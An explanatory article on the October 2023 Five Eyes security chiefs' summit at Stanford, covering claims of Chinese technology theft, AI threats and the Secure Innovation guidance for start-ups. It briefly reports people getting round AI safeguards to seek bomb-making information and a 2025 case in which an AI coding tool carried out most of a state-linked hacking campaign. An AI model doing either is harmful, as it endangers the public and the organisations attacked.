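# The Five Eyes Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Summit, Palo Alto, October 2023

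## The meeting at Stanford: who came, why and what took place

The Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Security Summit brought together security chiefs, technology executives and academics in Palo Alto, California, in October 2023. The main event was a panel discussion on 17 October at the Hoover Institution, a public policy think tank at Stanford University, where the heads of five countries' security services appeared together in public for the first time. They were Christopher Wray of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5, David Vigneault of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, Mike Burgess of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) and Andrew Hampton of the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS). They accused the Chinese government of stealing technology, including artificial intelligence, on an unprecedented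 scale, and released five security principles for companies. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

Sources differ on the event's name. The long name above is the FBI's, from its podcast episode *The Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Security Summit*. In *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023), New Zealand's NZSIS uses a slightly shorter version of the FBI's name in the photo caption, but "Emerging Threats, Innovation and Security summit" in the text. The second name is almost identical to Hoover's title for the panel, so NZSIS probably mistook the panel's name for that of the whole event.

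### The Five Eyes and the five services

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of secret contacts between British and American codebreakers during the Second World War, and the two countries formalized it in 1946, so some accounts date it to the war and others to the years after. Its core is still signals intelligence, the interception of communications, which agencies such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ carry out. None of these agencies appeared on stage at Stanford, and neither did the agencies that run spies abroad, such as the CIA and MI6.

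The five chiefs who came lead services that work mainly in their own countries, against foreign spies and terrorists. The Hoover Institution called them "internal security chiefs" in its account of the day, and The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023) uses "domestic intelligence chiefs". Both terms are more exact than "Five Eyes intelligence chiefs", which most headlines used. Four of the services gather intelligence, give security advice and leave arrests to the police. The fifth, the FBI, is also a police force, so its agents can arrest people suspected of stealing trade secrets and build cases for prosecutors.

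Hampton and Burgess both had backgrounds in signals intelligence. Hampton had led New Zealand's eavesdropping agency for seven years before moving to NZSIS, and Burgess, an electronics engineer, had spent most of his career in the field. McCallum had spent 27 years in MI5 and introduced himself on stage as "a career spook".

### From London to Palo Alto

The Stanford panel had a smaller forerunner, a joint address that McCallum and Wray gave to business and academic leaders on 6 July 2022 at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. In his speech (MI5, 2022), McCallum said that the heads of the two organisations had never before shared a public platform and were doing so to send "the clearest signal we can" about China. He told the audience that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly after their "stuff", not his.

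At the time of the same speech, MI5 was running seven times as many investigations as in 2018 and planned to expand its work on China further, but McCallum thought it both unaffordable and disproportionate for the agencies to take on the whole problem themselves. Companies and universities had to become harder targets, and the secret service wanted an audience because they first had to be told that they were targets. The arm of MI5 that gives such advice wanted to reach ten times more organisations, and McCallum said it would probably need a new name. By October 2023 it was called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA).

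McCallum also said in London that China was at the top of the Five Eyes heads' agenda. In May 2023 Five Eyes agencies and Microsoft warned that state-sponsored Chinese hackers were spying on critical infrastructure, according to Silicon UK's report on the Palo Alto summit, *Five Eyes Intelligence Heads Warn Of Chinese Cyber Espionage*. Wray then invited the other four chiefs to California. It is unclear whether he and McCallum already had a meeting of all five in mind in 2022, but in California they addressed the same kind of audience and repeated much of their message from London.

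Silicon Valley was an obvious place for the summit. Ahmed Banafa, a cybersecurity expert at San José State University, told ABC7 News that it had the highest concentration of AI companies in the United States. Wray gave a more specific reason during the panel, according to the Hoover Institution's (2023) transcript. He said that much of the innovation that interests China happens in very small companies, and that somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, the technology becomes worth stealing before the company has learned to protect it. The FBI already had an office for dealing with the private sector, and each of its 56 field offices had one coordinator for companies and another for universities. Wray wanted to reach beyond large corporations to start-ups and the venture capitalists who fund them.

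The chiefs also had some distrust to overcome. Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, reminded them that a few years earlier some Silicon Valley companies had not wanted to work with the Pentagon or the intelligence services. Vigneault answered that the services came with "a lot of stigma" and needed humility. (Hoover's transcript attributes this answer to Wray, but Rice had addressed the question to "David", and the speaker goes on to mention Bay Street, Toronto's financial district, and a business leader in Canada.) He recalled his first meeting with the heads of Canada's largest research universities, five or six years before. Hardly anyone spoke, and as soon as it ended one of the university heads asked to see him alone.

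### Hoover and Rice

The FBI convened the summit, and Hoover provided the stage and the moderator. The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023) describes Rice and Wray as joint hosts of the panel, and Wray thanked Hoover and Stanford for helping to put on the summit.

Rice and Wray had known each other for two decades. Rice was President George W. Bush's national security adviser on 11 September 2001, and later secretary of state. Wray, then in the leadership of the Justice Department, spent most of that day and the days and nights after it at FBI headquarters. Rice opened the panel with that history and thanked the Five Eyes partners for how quickly they had come to America's aid. She was also connected to the subject as a former provost of Stanford, whose people founded companies including Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems and Google. She announced that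 on 14 November Hoover would release the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, a guide for policymakers that she was co-chairing with the dean of engineering.

So the chiefs were in sympathetic company. Rice shared their view of China, and told the audience that the contest with Beijing was harder than the Cold War because the Soviet Union had never been an economic or technological equal. She did press them on whether governments were too slow to use new technology and whether early efforts against Chinese espionage had cast suspicion on people for their ethnic background. The transcript is a good record of what the chiefs wanted to say, but Rice asked nobody for evidence and there are no questions from the audience, so their claims were barely tested.

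### The week of 16 October

The five men were in Palo Alto by Monday 16 October. NZSIS and The Record give that date for the group photograph, which The Record credits to the FBI. That evening some or all of them dined with Rice, who mentioned the dinner on stage the next morning and said that Vigneault had brought guests from the private sector.

The panel began at 10:30 on Tuesday 17 October. The Stanford Daily reports that more than 450 people attended and that the discussion opened the summit. KTVU's *FBI and security leaders from 5 countries hold historic tech meeting* also describes the panel as the opening. However, NZSIS describes Monday's photograph as taken "during" the summit, which would mean it had already begun. If a single date is needed, 17 October is the safest choice because the public part took place that day.

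Rice asked each chief to introduce himself, then questioned them in turn. The discussion began with the threat and moved on to partnerships with business, the technologies at risk, the services' own use of AI, and universities. Wray said that some American universities now set aside office space for the FBI, which would have been unthinkable ten years earlier. Rice interjected, "Not yet Stanford," and Wray joked about peer pressure.

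The chiefs also used the meeting to recruit, or at least to advertise their services as employers. The services were competing for the same engineers as the companies they had come to warn. McCallum said he tells new staff on their first day that they will not become billionaires at MI5 and certainly will not be famous. Hampton admitted that his service had been forced to raise its pay. Wray said the FBI could not match private-sector salaries but offered mission, challenge and variety. He added that its staff get to do things to their adversaries that would probably be illegal in a company.

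McCallum mentioned the five principles, and Rice asked whether he meant to keep them from the audience. He referred people to the website instead of reading the principles out. "Apparently, this was supposed to be released later," Rice said.

The chiefs also spoke publicly outside the panel that Tuesday. ABC7 News quotes statements by Wray, Burgess and McCallum that are not in Hoover's transcript, and McCallum gave the BBC an interview, which MyInd's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage* (2023) reported at second hand. The separate settings explain some differences in the coverage. The Record noted that McCallum had not identified the states behind a "sharp rise" in commercial espionage, while ABC7 News reported that he named the Chinese Communist Party the same day. He seems to have been more guarded in one statement than in the other, and a quotation from "the summit" could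 come from either.

Reports differ on when the closed meetings took place. CBS News, in *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft*, reported that the chiefs met privately on Wednesday, which would be 18 October, with 15 leading Silicon Valley executives and with Stanford University. But according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2023), Tuesday's public comments followed meetings with private companies, and Hardcastle (2023), in *Five Eyes intel chiefs warn China's IP theft program now at 'unprecedented'*, included discussions with executives in Tuesday's programme. MyInd mentions a closed session with entrepreneurs and investors.

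These accounts can be reconciled. Most likely, the chiefs held several private meetings over two or three days and CBS described one of them. Only CBS gives the figure of 15 executives. The discussions are known only in outline, and only from the government side. Wray told CBS that the companies had described some of their needs and how they thought they could help.

The chiefs reached their largest audience on Sunday 22 October, when CBS broadcast correspondent Scott Pelley's interview with all five on *60 Minutes*, its weekly news magazine. Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October, ten days before the panel, and by the time of the broadcast the war in Gaza dominated the news. According to *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the war had overshadowed the meeting.

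### What was new, and what came after

Reports of the week describe many firsts, some of them wrongly. Wray said on stage that the five chiefs meet "all the time", but that appearing together in public was unprecedented, "at least in our experience and knowledge". KTVU reported that they had never been photographed together before.

Some writers misstated what was new about the chiefs' joint appearance. Silicon UK wrote that the Five Eyes members had never before joined publicly to call out China, though the same article describes their warning about Chinese hackers five months earlier. In *Note from Asha*, the former FBI agent Asha Rangappa treated the television interview as the chiefs' public debut and read the choice of a Sunday-night broadcast as a sign of extreme alarm. The chiefs had already appeared together five days earlier, on a university stage. CBS News' *More from the "Five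 Eyes" intelligence chiefs' warning to 60 Minutes* correctly places their first joint appearance in the week before the programme.

The Stanford Daily and Silicon UK both called the event the "first" summit of its name, which suggests that the organisers left room for a second. The five countries' follow-up, launched on 28 October 2024, was shared security guidance for young technology companies. ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, presented the guidance as a sequel to the Palo Alto meeting in its announcement, *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024).

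Vigneault retired from the Canadian service in July 2024, and Wray, who had brought the five together, left the FBI in January 2025. Burgess stayed at ASIO and kept making the case in public. AAP's *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat* covers a later speech he gave to Australia's corporate regulator. McCallum was still director general of MI5 on 13 October 2026, when he spoke again at Thames House, this time to give his annual threat update. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* discusses that update.

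## The security chiefs' case: Chinese theft of technology and the danger from AI

The chiefs made parts of their argument on the panel, to reporters and on *60 Minutes*, and it is stronger when the parts are taken together.

### Theft on top of spying

Burgess conceded to Pelley that all countries spy, and added "Our countries spy", in an exchange reproduced in Hot Air's *'Five Eyes' Warn Silicon Valley* (2023). He objected to China's wholesale theft of intellectual property combined with its acquisition of expertise, not to its wanting secrets. China gets much of the expertise through academic exchange, joint ventures and company purchases. Burgess accepted that these were legitimate in themselves, but said on the panel that linking them with theft amplifies the harm. He did not explain why, but presumably a stolen design is worth much less to people who lack the know-how to build from it.

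RNZ's *Chinese agent caught infiltrating Australian research institution, spy chief claims* (2023) reports Burgess's example of an Australian company that sold a product "similar to a motion detector" around the world until its sales suddenly dropped. Then customers began returning broken units, which turned out to be copies with inferior parts. The company traced the problem to an international conference, where someone had offered to share information with an employee and plugged a USB stick into the employee's laptop. Malware from the stick later let the thieves into the corporate network. Burgess said Chinese intelligence passed the designs to a state-owned enterprise, which mass-produced the product and undercut the original. In traditional espionage, the government would have kept the secrets instead of giving them to a competitor. Burgess did not name the company or give a date, so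 outsiders cannot confirm the story.

His position was narrower than much of the coverage suggests. He said on the panel that China has a right to prosper and innovate, and that Australia had gained from its rise and hoped to keep gaining. But if much of the expertise is transferred legally, someone has to decide when an exchange becomes what he called "mischievous", and he offered no test for that.

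Wray said China uses hackers and professional spies to steal technology, but also recruits insiders in companies and gives tasks to "non-traditional collectors", people who are not spies by trade. Joint ventures and investments that look innocuous make these methods easier, he said. A business partner, for example, is well placed to find an employee worth recruiting, and the employee can get into the company's computer system without hacking.

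The BBC, which interviewed McCallum during the summit, reported that in the previous year MI5 had seen more than 20 instances of Chinese companies considering or attempting to gain access to sensitive British technology through investments or other arrangements that hid China's full role. At least two of the companies had tried to avoid the scrutiny that British law requires. MI5 and its allies had also disrupted the purchase of a technology company with links to military supply chains. On *60 Minutes*, Wray said that Chinese businesses had also tried to buy land and infrastructure in ways that raised security concerns.

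The chiefs also had to show that the Chinese state was behind the thefts. Computer Weekly's *Five Eyes chiefs warn of Chinese spying campaign to steal high-tech secrets* quotes Wray on an "eerie correlation" between what thieves took, or tried to take, and the priority sectors in China's five-year plans. The correlation is suggestive, but Chinese companies have their own reasons to want technology in sectors their government favours, so companies stealing entirely for themselves could produce much the same pattern.

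Vigneault said that China had passed legislation to force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence service. He probably meant the National Intelligence Law of 2017. If so, he overstated its reach, because it places the duty on organisations and citizens, not on everyone of Chinese descent. The law is still a serious worry for a laboratory that employs Chinese citizens with family in China.

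Wray's comparisons are harder to assess. On the panel he said that China had a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined, and that its haul of stolen data on people and companies was the world's largest "by orders of magnitude". On television, according to CBS News, he said China had stolen more American data than all other nations combined. He gave no figures for these claims. Taken literally, the comparison of hacking programs includes the American one, whose size is secret.

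McCallum said that MI5 had long protected government and military secrets and critical infrastructure, but the technology at stake was now in university research, start-ups and university spin-outs. He told CBS that the people who work there "probably don't think national security is about them". MI5 believed that a Chinese company had acquired stolen research data from a leading British university, and that there had been attempts to get round the management controls at two others. McCallum and Vigneault both warned universities about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. McCallum said a university probably did not want the PLA to sponsor a PhD student in advanced robotics. Vigneault pointed to seven Chinese universities associated with the PLA, and to a commission under Xi Jinping that links civilian technology to military use. If that system works as well as he said,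 research that looks harmless in a Canadian laboratory could be used in a weapon.

### AI as a target and as a tool

Wray wanted to protect emerging technologies against both theft and misuse, according to GovConExec's *US Launches Emerging Technology Summit With Five Eyes Partners*. He raised both concerns about AI.

He spoke only briefly about theft, saying that America led the world in AI and so the Chinese were "keenly interested" in stealing it. This is an argument from motive, and the chiefs did not identify any of the cases they described as a theft of AI, although AI came first in Wray's list of targets. The NSA (2026) and the FBI later accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a method nobody on the panel mentioned.

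Wray said AI was already raising "junior varsity" bad actors to varsity level and would soon make the best ones far more dangerous. It could find vulnerabilities in software, write the code to exploit them and compose more convincing spear-phishing messages, which trick a chosen victim into opening a file or giving up a password. Criminals who pretend to have kidnapped a child could imitate the child's voice on the phone. Wray also told reporters that people had got round AI safeguards to search for ways to build a bomb, and that AI was helping terrorists translate propaganda. McCallum was more worried about public opinion. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit* quotes him as saying that deepfakes could cause "confusion and dissension and chaos", and that hostile intelligence services would not be the only ones to use them.

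China has already stolen a huge store of personal and corporate records, but these are of limited use if analysts have to read them by hand. Wray feared that AI would make the records usable, and so make China's hacking program, the largest in the world, much more effective. McCallum told the BBC that combining AI with such data might also offer a far more effective way to interfere in politics.

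It is unclear how much of this the chiefs believed was already happening. The Reuters story in the Taipei Times reported that they accused China of using AI for hacking and spying, but on stage Wray mostly spoke of what AI could do. He mentioned AI-assisted spear phishing, "which the Chinese, among others, use very actively", though he may have meant spear phishing in general. The most concrete use of AI in espionage described on the panel was MI5's own. McCallum said that its bugs collect thousands of hours of audio, which AI translates and searches for clues.

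Wray's forecast about hacking has since proved right. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The AI did most of the work, including finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. It also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, as Wray feared would happen with the much larger store of stolen data.

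On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They expected AI to transform attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to be broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

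The officials who signed this statement came from bodies such as the NSA and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts, not from the five services on the Stanford panel, so a separate group had reached much the same view as Wray. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI, but named no country and described no incident. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes two people outside government who shared the agencies' alarm, but both work for companies that sell cyber security.

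### The cases offered as proof

The wind-turbine theft is the best documented of the chiefs' examples, because it went to trial. Wray told reporters that an American company had entered a form of joint venture with a Chinese state-owned enterprise, which recruited an insider and stole the company's key technology. He said the company had to cut "hundreds, maybe even thousands" of jobs. The details fit American Superconductor (AMSC) and its Chinese customer Sinovel.

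AMSC made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid, and Sinovel had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and steal from his employer. In March 2011 he secretly downloaded source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel made software from the code and installed it in several turbines in Massachusetts, whose American builders helped bring the company to justice.

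A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the court found later that year that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. It fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum, and Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution. By then AMSC had lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, and more than $1 billion in shareholder equity.

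The theft was real and the damage severe, but the case is weaker evidence of a state campaign. Prosecutors charged Sinovel, two of its employees and Karabasevic, not the Chinese government, and said the motive was to avoid paying AMSC. The Justice Department described a supply contract where Wray spoke of a "joint venture", and his figure of "thousands" of jobs was too high. The theft was also 12 years old when he cited it.

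The case of the visiting professor was much more recent, from September 2023, but Burgess disclosed little about it and named neither the academic nor the institution. The professor was a genuine academic whom Chinese intelligence had recruited, paid and sent to Australia with "a shopping list of intelligence requirements". Giannini, in *ASIO chief reveals Chinese interference plot details*, adds that a PhD research assignment matched the list. ASIO worked with the research institution and removed the academic from the country before, in Burgess's words, any harm was done. The removal did not test the evidence as a trial would have.

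Burgess also said that similar things were happening every day in Australia and the United States. Giannini reports that ASIO carried out seven major disruptions of espionage and foreign interference in 2023, down from 12 the year before. Both statements can be true, because most attempts may be minor or go unstopped.

The case of the Canadian drone parts involved Russia rather than China and, as far as Vigneault said, no theft. Working with Ukrainian partners, the Canadian service discovered that Russia was using a Canadian company's components to guide drones that killed Ukrainians. It told the head of the company, who had known nothing about it. Vigneault told the story to show how a concrete example can win over a sceptical executive, and to warn that Russia was using front companies to get round sanctions. He did not name the company or the component. The Hoover Institution transcript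 wrongly attributes his answer to Wray.

The FBI's figures are the broadest evidence and the hardest to interpret. Wray told *60 Minutes* that the bureau had about 2,000 active investigations into the Chinese government's efforts to steal information. He told reporters of a 1,300 per cent (fourteenfold) increase "over the last several years", and said the FBI had recently been opening a new investigation about every 12 hours. At that pace it would open about 730 a year, so a total of 2,000 is plausible if each stays open for a little under three years.

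But an investigation does not prove theft, and the total covers "other secrets" and personal data as well as trade secrets. The figures also did not show that the problem was still growing in 2023, because Wray had already cited more than 2,000 investigations, and a new case about every 12 hours, in a speech in January 2022.

### From LinkedIn approaches to fake job adverts

McCallum gave his main figure on *60 Minutes*, where he said MI5 had seen more than 20,000 "examples" of disguised approaches on professional networking sites to people in Britain who had security clearance or worked in interesting areas of technology. The BBC reported it as more than 20,000 *people*, double the previous figure. The two counts could differ because a spy can approach one person several times. McCallum did not say how many people had replied or given anything away, so the figure does not show how often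 the Chinese approaches worked.

Burgess described how a Chinese agent can pose as a consultant or conference host and invite a businessman to a third country, CBS News reported. During the trip, the agent may get into the computer in the businessman's hotel room and steal his company's intellectual property.

The same five services returned to the subject on 3 June 2026 with a joint bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls it the partnership's first of its kind. In 2023 the spies mostly wrote to their targets, but according to the bulletin, China's military intelligence services were now also placing job adverts for targets to answer. ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) names LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork among the sites.

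The adverts typically offer work as a foreign policy or defence analyst for a consultancy or think tank. The recruiters rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information, interview them online and ask for a trial report on a subject such as China's foreign relations. Then they say the client wants more privileged information, and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, through services such as PayPal and Western Union or in cryptocurrency. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* reprints the New Zealand service's 2024 case study of a similar progression. The first request is harmless, and by the time the writers realise whom they are working for, they have often shared things they should not have.

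The bulletin supports McCallum's account of the method but says much less about technology. The targets it describes are mainly officials, soldiers and others with access to government information, including journalists and think tank staff. The Canadian service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) says that the spies were after "privileged military, political and economic intelligence". Most of that is traditional espionage, which Burgess had distinguished from the theft of technology.

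### Differences among the five

Wray used the strongest language. He called China the "defining threat of this generation" and compared its government to East Germany with the technology of Silicon Valley. McCallum thought there was no need to be "foaming with moral outrage" when states seek an advantage. Burgess told reporters that he generally did not name countries but that China deserved to be named. Australia was repairing relations with Beijing at the time, and its prime minister had just agreed to visit.

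Hampton was the most cautious. On stage he named China as one of several countries that spied on New Zealand, but the summit press release that NZSIS published the same day mentions only "foreign states" and "bad actors". By June 2026 NZSIS was openly naming China's military intelligence services. None of the five wanted to cut economic ties with China altogether. The BBC reported that they considered this unrealistic and damaging.

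The security chiefs discussed Russia mostly as a familiar enemy. McCallum told *60 Minutes* that Britain had removed undeclared Russian intelligence officers after the 2018 poisoning of a former double agent in Salisbury, and had expelled more diplomats since the invasion of Ukraine. He expected Russia to turn to other means, including hacking. Wray described how the FBI and its partners had turned Russian malware called Snake against itself.

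The chiefs also accused China of intimidating its critics abroad. Wray told CBS that China used Operation Fox Hunt, officially a search for fugitives wanted for corruption, to stalk and harass dissidents in other countries. On the panel he described a student at a major American university who had praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within 24 hours, he said, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China, and the parents were on the phone in a panic.

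## The advice to companies: the Five Principles and the Secure Innovation guidance

The chiefs wanted companies to protect themselves without closing themselves off. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, McCallum said on the panel that it would be a "false victory" to make the average start-up as hard an intelligence target as MI5. Foreign staff, outside investors and joint research give spies a way in, but they also help a young technology company grow, so shutting them all out would damage the company.

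Hampton went further and called security and innovation "entirely compatible", arguing that products with security built in from the start are more valuable and easier to sell. That is plausible for software, where customers may pay more for a secure product, but it is less clear who would reward a start-up for turning down an investor on security grounds.

McCallum also stressed that MI5 wrote its advice with people from the industries concerned, rather than "in our own bunker", to keep it workable. Hampton said agencies like his could no longer tell companies how to manage their risks. The advice is voluntary, but it refers companies to binding laws on exports and foreign investment.

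Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, explains the reasoning in *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. Foreign states weigh risks against benefits when they choose a target, so they are less likely to choose a company that is harder to steal from and more likely to notice a theft. On this view, a start-up does not need perfect security. But the argument is weaker for a company whose technology nobody else has, since a spy cannot get it from an easier target.

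### Launches in 2021, 2023 and 2024

The Five Principles are also the chapter headings of the Secure Innovation guidance, and both had a launch in October, so the two are easy to confuse. The guidance is older. In Britain, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and NPSA's predecessor first published it in May 2021. The NCSC said at the time that the two agencies had consulted emerging technology companies.

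On 17 October 2023 the five chiefs released the Five Principles. The same day Britain released an updated version of its Secure Innovation guidance and a Quick Start Guide for founders with little security expertise (Infosecurity Magazine, *Five Eyes Warn Deep Tech Start-Ups Against Nation-State Threats*, 2023). The full guidance remained a British project until 28 October 2024, when all five countries had their own versions. RNZ (2024) reported the launch in New Zealand, where the date was 29 October.

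### What the principles ask of a company

NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* describes each principle in a sentence or so. Most of the detail below comes from *Secure Innovation* (2023), the British booklet for companies by NPSA and the UK cyber security centre.

"Know the threats" means working out who might want the company's technology and how they could get it. The booklet names states, competitors and criminals. A state may want the technology to catch up with others, gain a military advantage or repress its own people, and its use in repression could ruin the developer's reputation. The American and New Zealand versions list seven ways they could get the technology: insiders, hacking, physical theft, foreign travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers.

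"Secure your environment" covers the company's own people, premises and computers. A board member should take responsibility for security, and the company should identify its critical assets, the things it could not survive without. These may include people and know-how as well as designs or code. NPSA and the UK cyber security centre accept that a small company cannot protect everything, so they tell it to start with these assets. The company should give access to them only to trusted people who need it, and keep backups separate from its main system.

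The computer security advice is basic: firewalls, antivirus software, prompt updates, multi-factor authentication and a way to wipe lost phones. Attackers can also try to recruit a company's staff. In 2020 criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malware at one of the company's factories, but the plan failed because the employee reported it.

Under "Secure your products", developers should consider security from the beginning and ship products with safe settings on by default. The company also needs a plan for its intellectual property, including which countries' laws apply. The American version, ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, warns that many intellectual property rights hold only in the countries that granted them, and that legal protection does not make an idea secure. GCSB and NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*, from New Zealand's eavesdropping agency and its security service, recommends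 a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, many of them written by outsiders. The list helps a company find out quickly whether it depends on a faulty component.

"Secure your partnerships" covers four questions: why the company is collaborating, with whom, what it will share and how it will protect that. ODNI's checklist for assessing a partner includes the source of the partner's money, any links to foreign armed forces, police or security services, and whether a government could force the partner to hand over data. Non-disclosure agreements are worth having, but ODNI thinks they are unlikely to stop a partner who is hostile from the start.

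The British guidance illustrates the danger with the case of Smiths (Harlow), a precision engineering company that agreed an £8 million deal with China's Future Aerospace in October 2017. After receiving the first £3 million, but before the deal was complete, it shared sensitive details and committed to train the Chinese company's engineers. NPSA and the UK cyber security centre, drawing on press reports, say Future Aerospace then withdrew, citing difficulties with approval in China. The British company also reportedly lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links to China. By February 2020 it faced administration, a form of insolvency, and blamed Future Aerospace, which it accused of stealing its intellectual property.

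"Secure your growth" deals with what changes as a company expands. Staff travel more, so the company should consider the risks of each trip. Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a technology to a foreign customer may require a licence. Foreign governments may also have a legal right to data stored in their country or passing through it.

A growing company can no longer rely on everyone knowing one another, so it should screen new recruits, with stricter checks for riskier roles. The suggested checks cover identity, employment and education history, criminal and financial records, and references. They also cover nationality and immigration status, which is relevant to the complaints of profiling discussed in the next section.

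Screening new staff has limits. The booklet uses the Sinovel case, in which a wind turbine company stole an American supplier's source code, to show why the integrity of staff matters. It wrongly dates the conviction to 2011, the year of the theft, instead of 2018. Sinovel recruited the thief when he already worked for the supplier's subsidiary, so a check at hiring would probably not have stopped him. The booklet's advice to keep monitoring and talking to staff is more relevant to this case. ODNI's warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth and changes in work patterns, though most people who show one of these are not spies.

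Finally, a company should assume that someone will breach its security. It needs a plan that sets out whom to call, who takes the critical decisions and how to record what happened.

### Separate advice for investors

Investors have their own booklet, which appeals mainly to their financial interest, because they may lose their money if someone steals the technology of a start-up they have backed. They are also well placed to insist on security, because founders need their funds.

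Before putting money into a company, investors should find out who else has a stake in it, whether any of these other investors come from a country hostile to Britain, and whether their involvement could prevent a later sale. After investing, they should ask whether the board discusses security, whether the company checks its suppliers and whether it has tested its incident plan. ODNI suggests writing security requirements into the funding agreement.

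The booklet also gives investors an example of how spies approach staff. In 2018 the United States indicted Xu Yanjun, reportedly a senior officer in China's Ministry of State Security. He allegedly paid an engineer $3,500 plus expenses to speak at a Chinese university, then asked about the composite materials the engineer's company used. Investors who know of such cases may question similar paid trips.

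### How the national versions differ

The five governments advertised "consistent and consolidated advice", but the documents vary a great deal. NZSIS's *Secure Innovation* page explains that each country produced its own guidance from the shared principles. *The spies guide to keeping secrets* (Wright, 2024) contrasted New Zealand's 33 pages with Australia's two-page "placemat". Australia's security service also has separate guidance, Secure Your Success, which an Australian Department of Home Affairs factsheet recommends.

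The Canadian service's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) addresses researchers as well as companies and investors. The company version of the Government of Canada's *Secure Innovation* is much shorter than the British booklet. It has no list of staff checks and no advice on travel, export controls or incident plans, though the Canadian advice for investors mentions travel and foreign laws.

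The countries also differ in what they say about China and Russia:

- The American version names both. ODNI warns companies about China's National Intelligence Law and about SORM, a surveillance system that lets Russia's security service monitor communications covertly.
- New Zealand describes China's power to compel companies and citizens, and warns that New Zealand businesses operating there are subject to the same laws. Its case studies refer only to a "foreign state".
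- The British booklets mention Chinese and Russian spies and thieves in case studies, but their general advice on threats names neither country. The investors' booklet also points readers to guidance on opportunities with China.
- Canada refers to "hostile state actors" and names no country.

The wording does not reliably show what the services think. McCallum named China when he launched the shared campaign, in the British version of ODNI's announcement, but the general advice in his own service's booklet does not name it. The difference still matters to readers, because a Canadian founder who read only the Canadian page would not learn which countries' investors deserve the closest look.

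The American version is now on ODNI's archive site, which is no longer updated and may have broken links. Most of its advice still applies, but companies should check export controls and sanctions elsewhere.

### An invented example: an AI start-up and an overseas fund

In a hypothetical case, a British company of ten people has trained an AI model to predict faults in jet engines. Its most valuable assets are its training data, which came from airlines, and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. An overseas fund offers £4 million for a 20 per cent stake and asks to examine the technology.

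Under the guidance, the founders would start by putting one director in charge of security and listing their critical assets: the weights, the data, the training code and perhaps two engineers who know how the whole system works. If all ten employees can download the weights, the founders should limit access to the few who need it. Backups need the same protection, because a stolen backup is as useful to a thief as the original.

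Next they would investigate who owns the fund, where its money comes from, whether it has ties to an army or a security service, and whether its government could make it share what it learns. They should also ask whether their airline customers would still trust the company with their data after the deal.

The fund does not need a copy of the weights to judge the model. The founders could demonstrate it on their own computers, share test results and hold back the training data, at least until the fund has paid. The Smiths (Harlow) case shows the risk of handing over more after a first payment. A contract should cover what happens to shared information if the deal collapses. Since jet engines have military uses, the founders should also check whether sending software or technical details abroad requires an export licence.

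British law requires investors to get clearance for certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. The requirement generally applies to stakes above 25 per cent, so it probably wouldn't cover the fund's 20 per cent, but the parties could notify the government voluntarily. Notifying the government need not prevent an honest deal. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the government cleared 95.6 per cent of the notifications it reviewed without further action.

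Several threats would remain even if the founders did all this. A fund can hide its real backers behind other companies, and a team of ten has little chance of tracing them. One of the trusted engineers could still copy the weights, and basic computer security might not keep out a determined state hacker. A customer could distil the model, using its answers to train a rival, without access to the weights. The British booklet does not mention model weights or distillation, or suggest where else the founders could raise £4 million.

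### Whether companies use the advice, and whether it works

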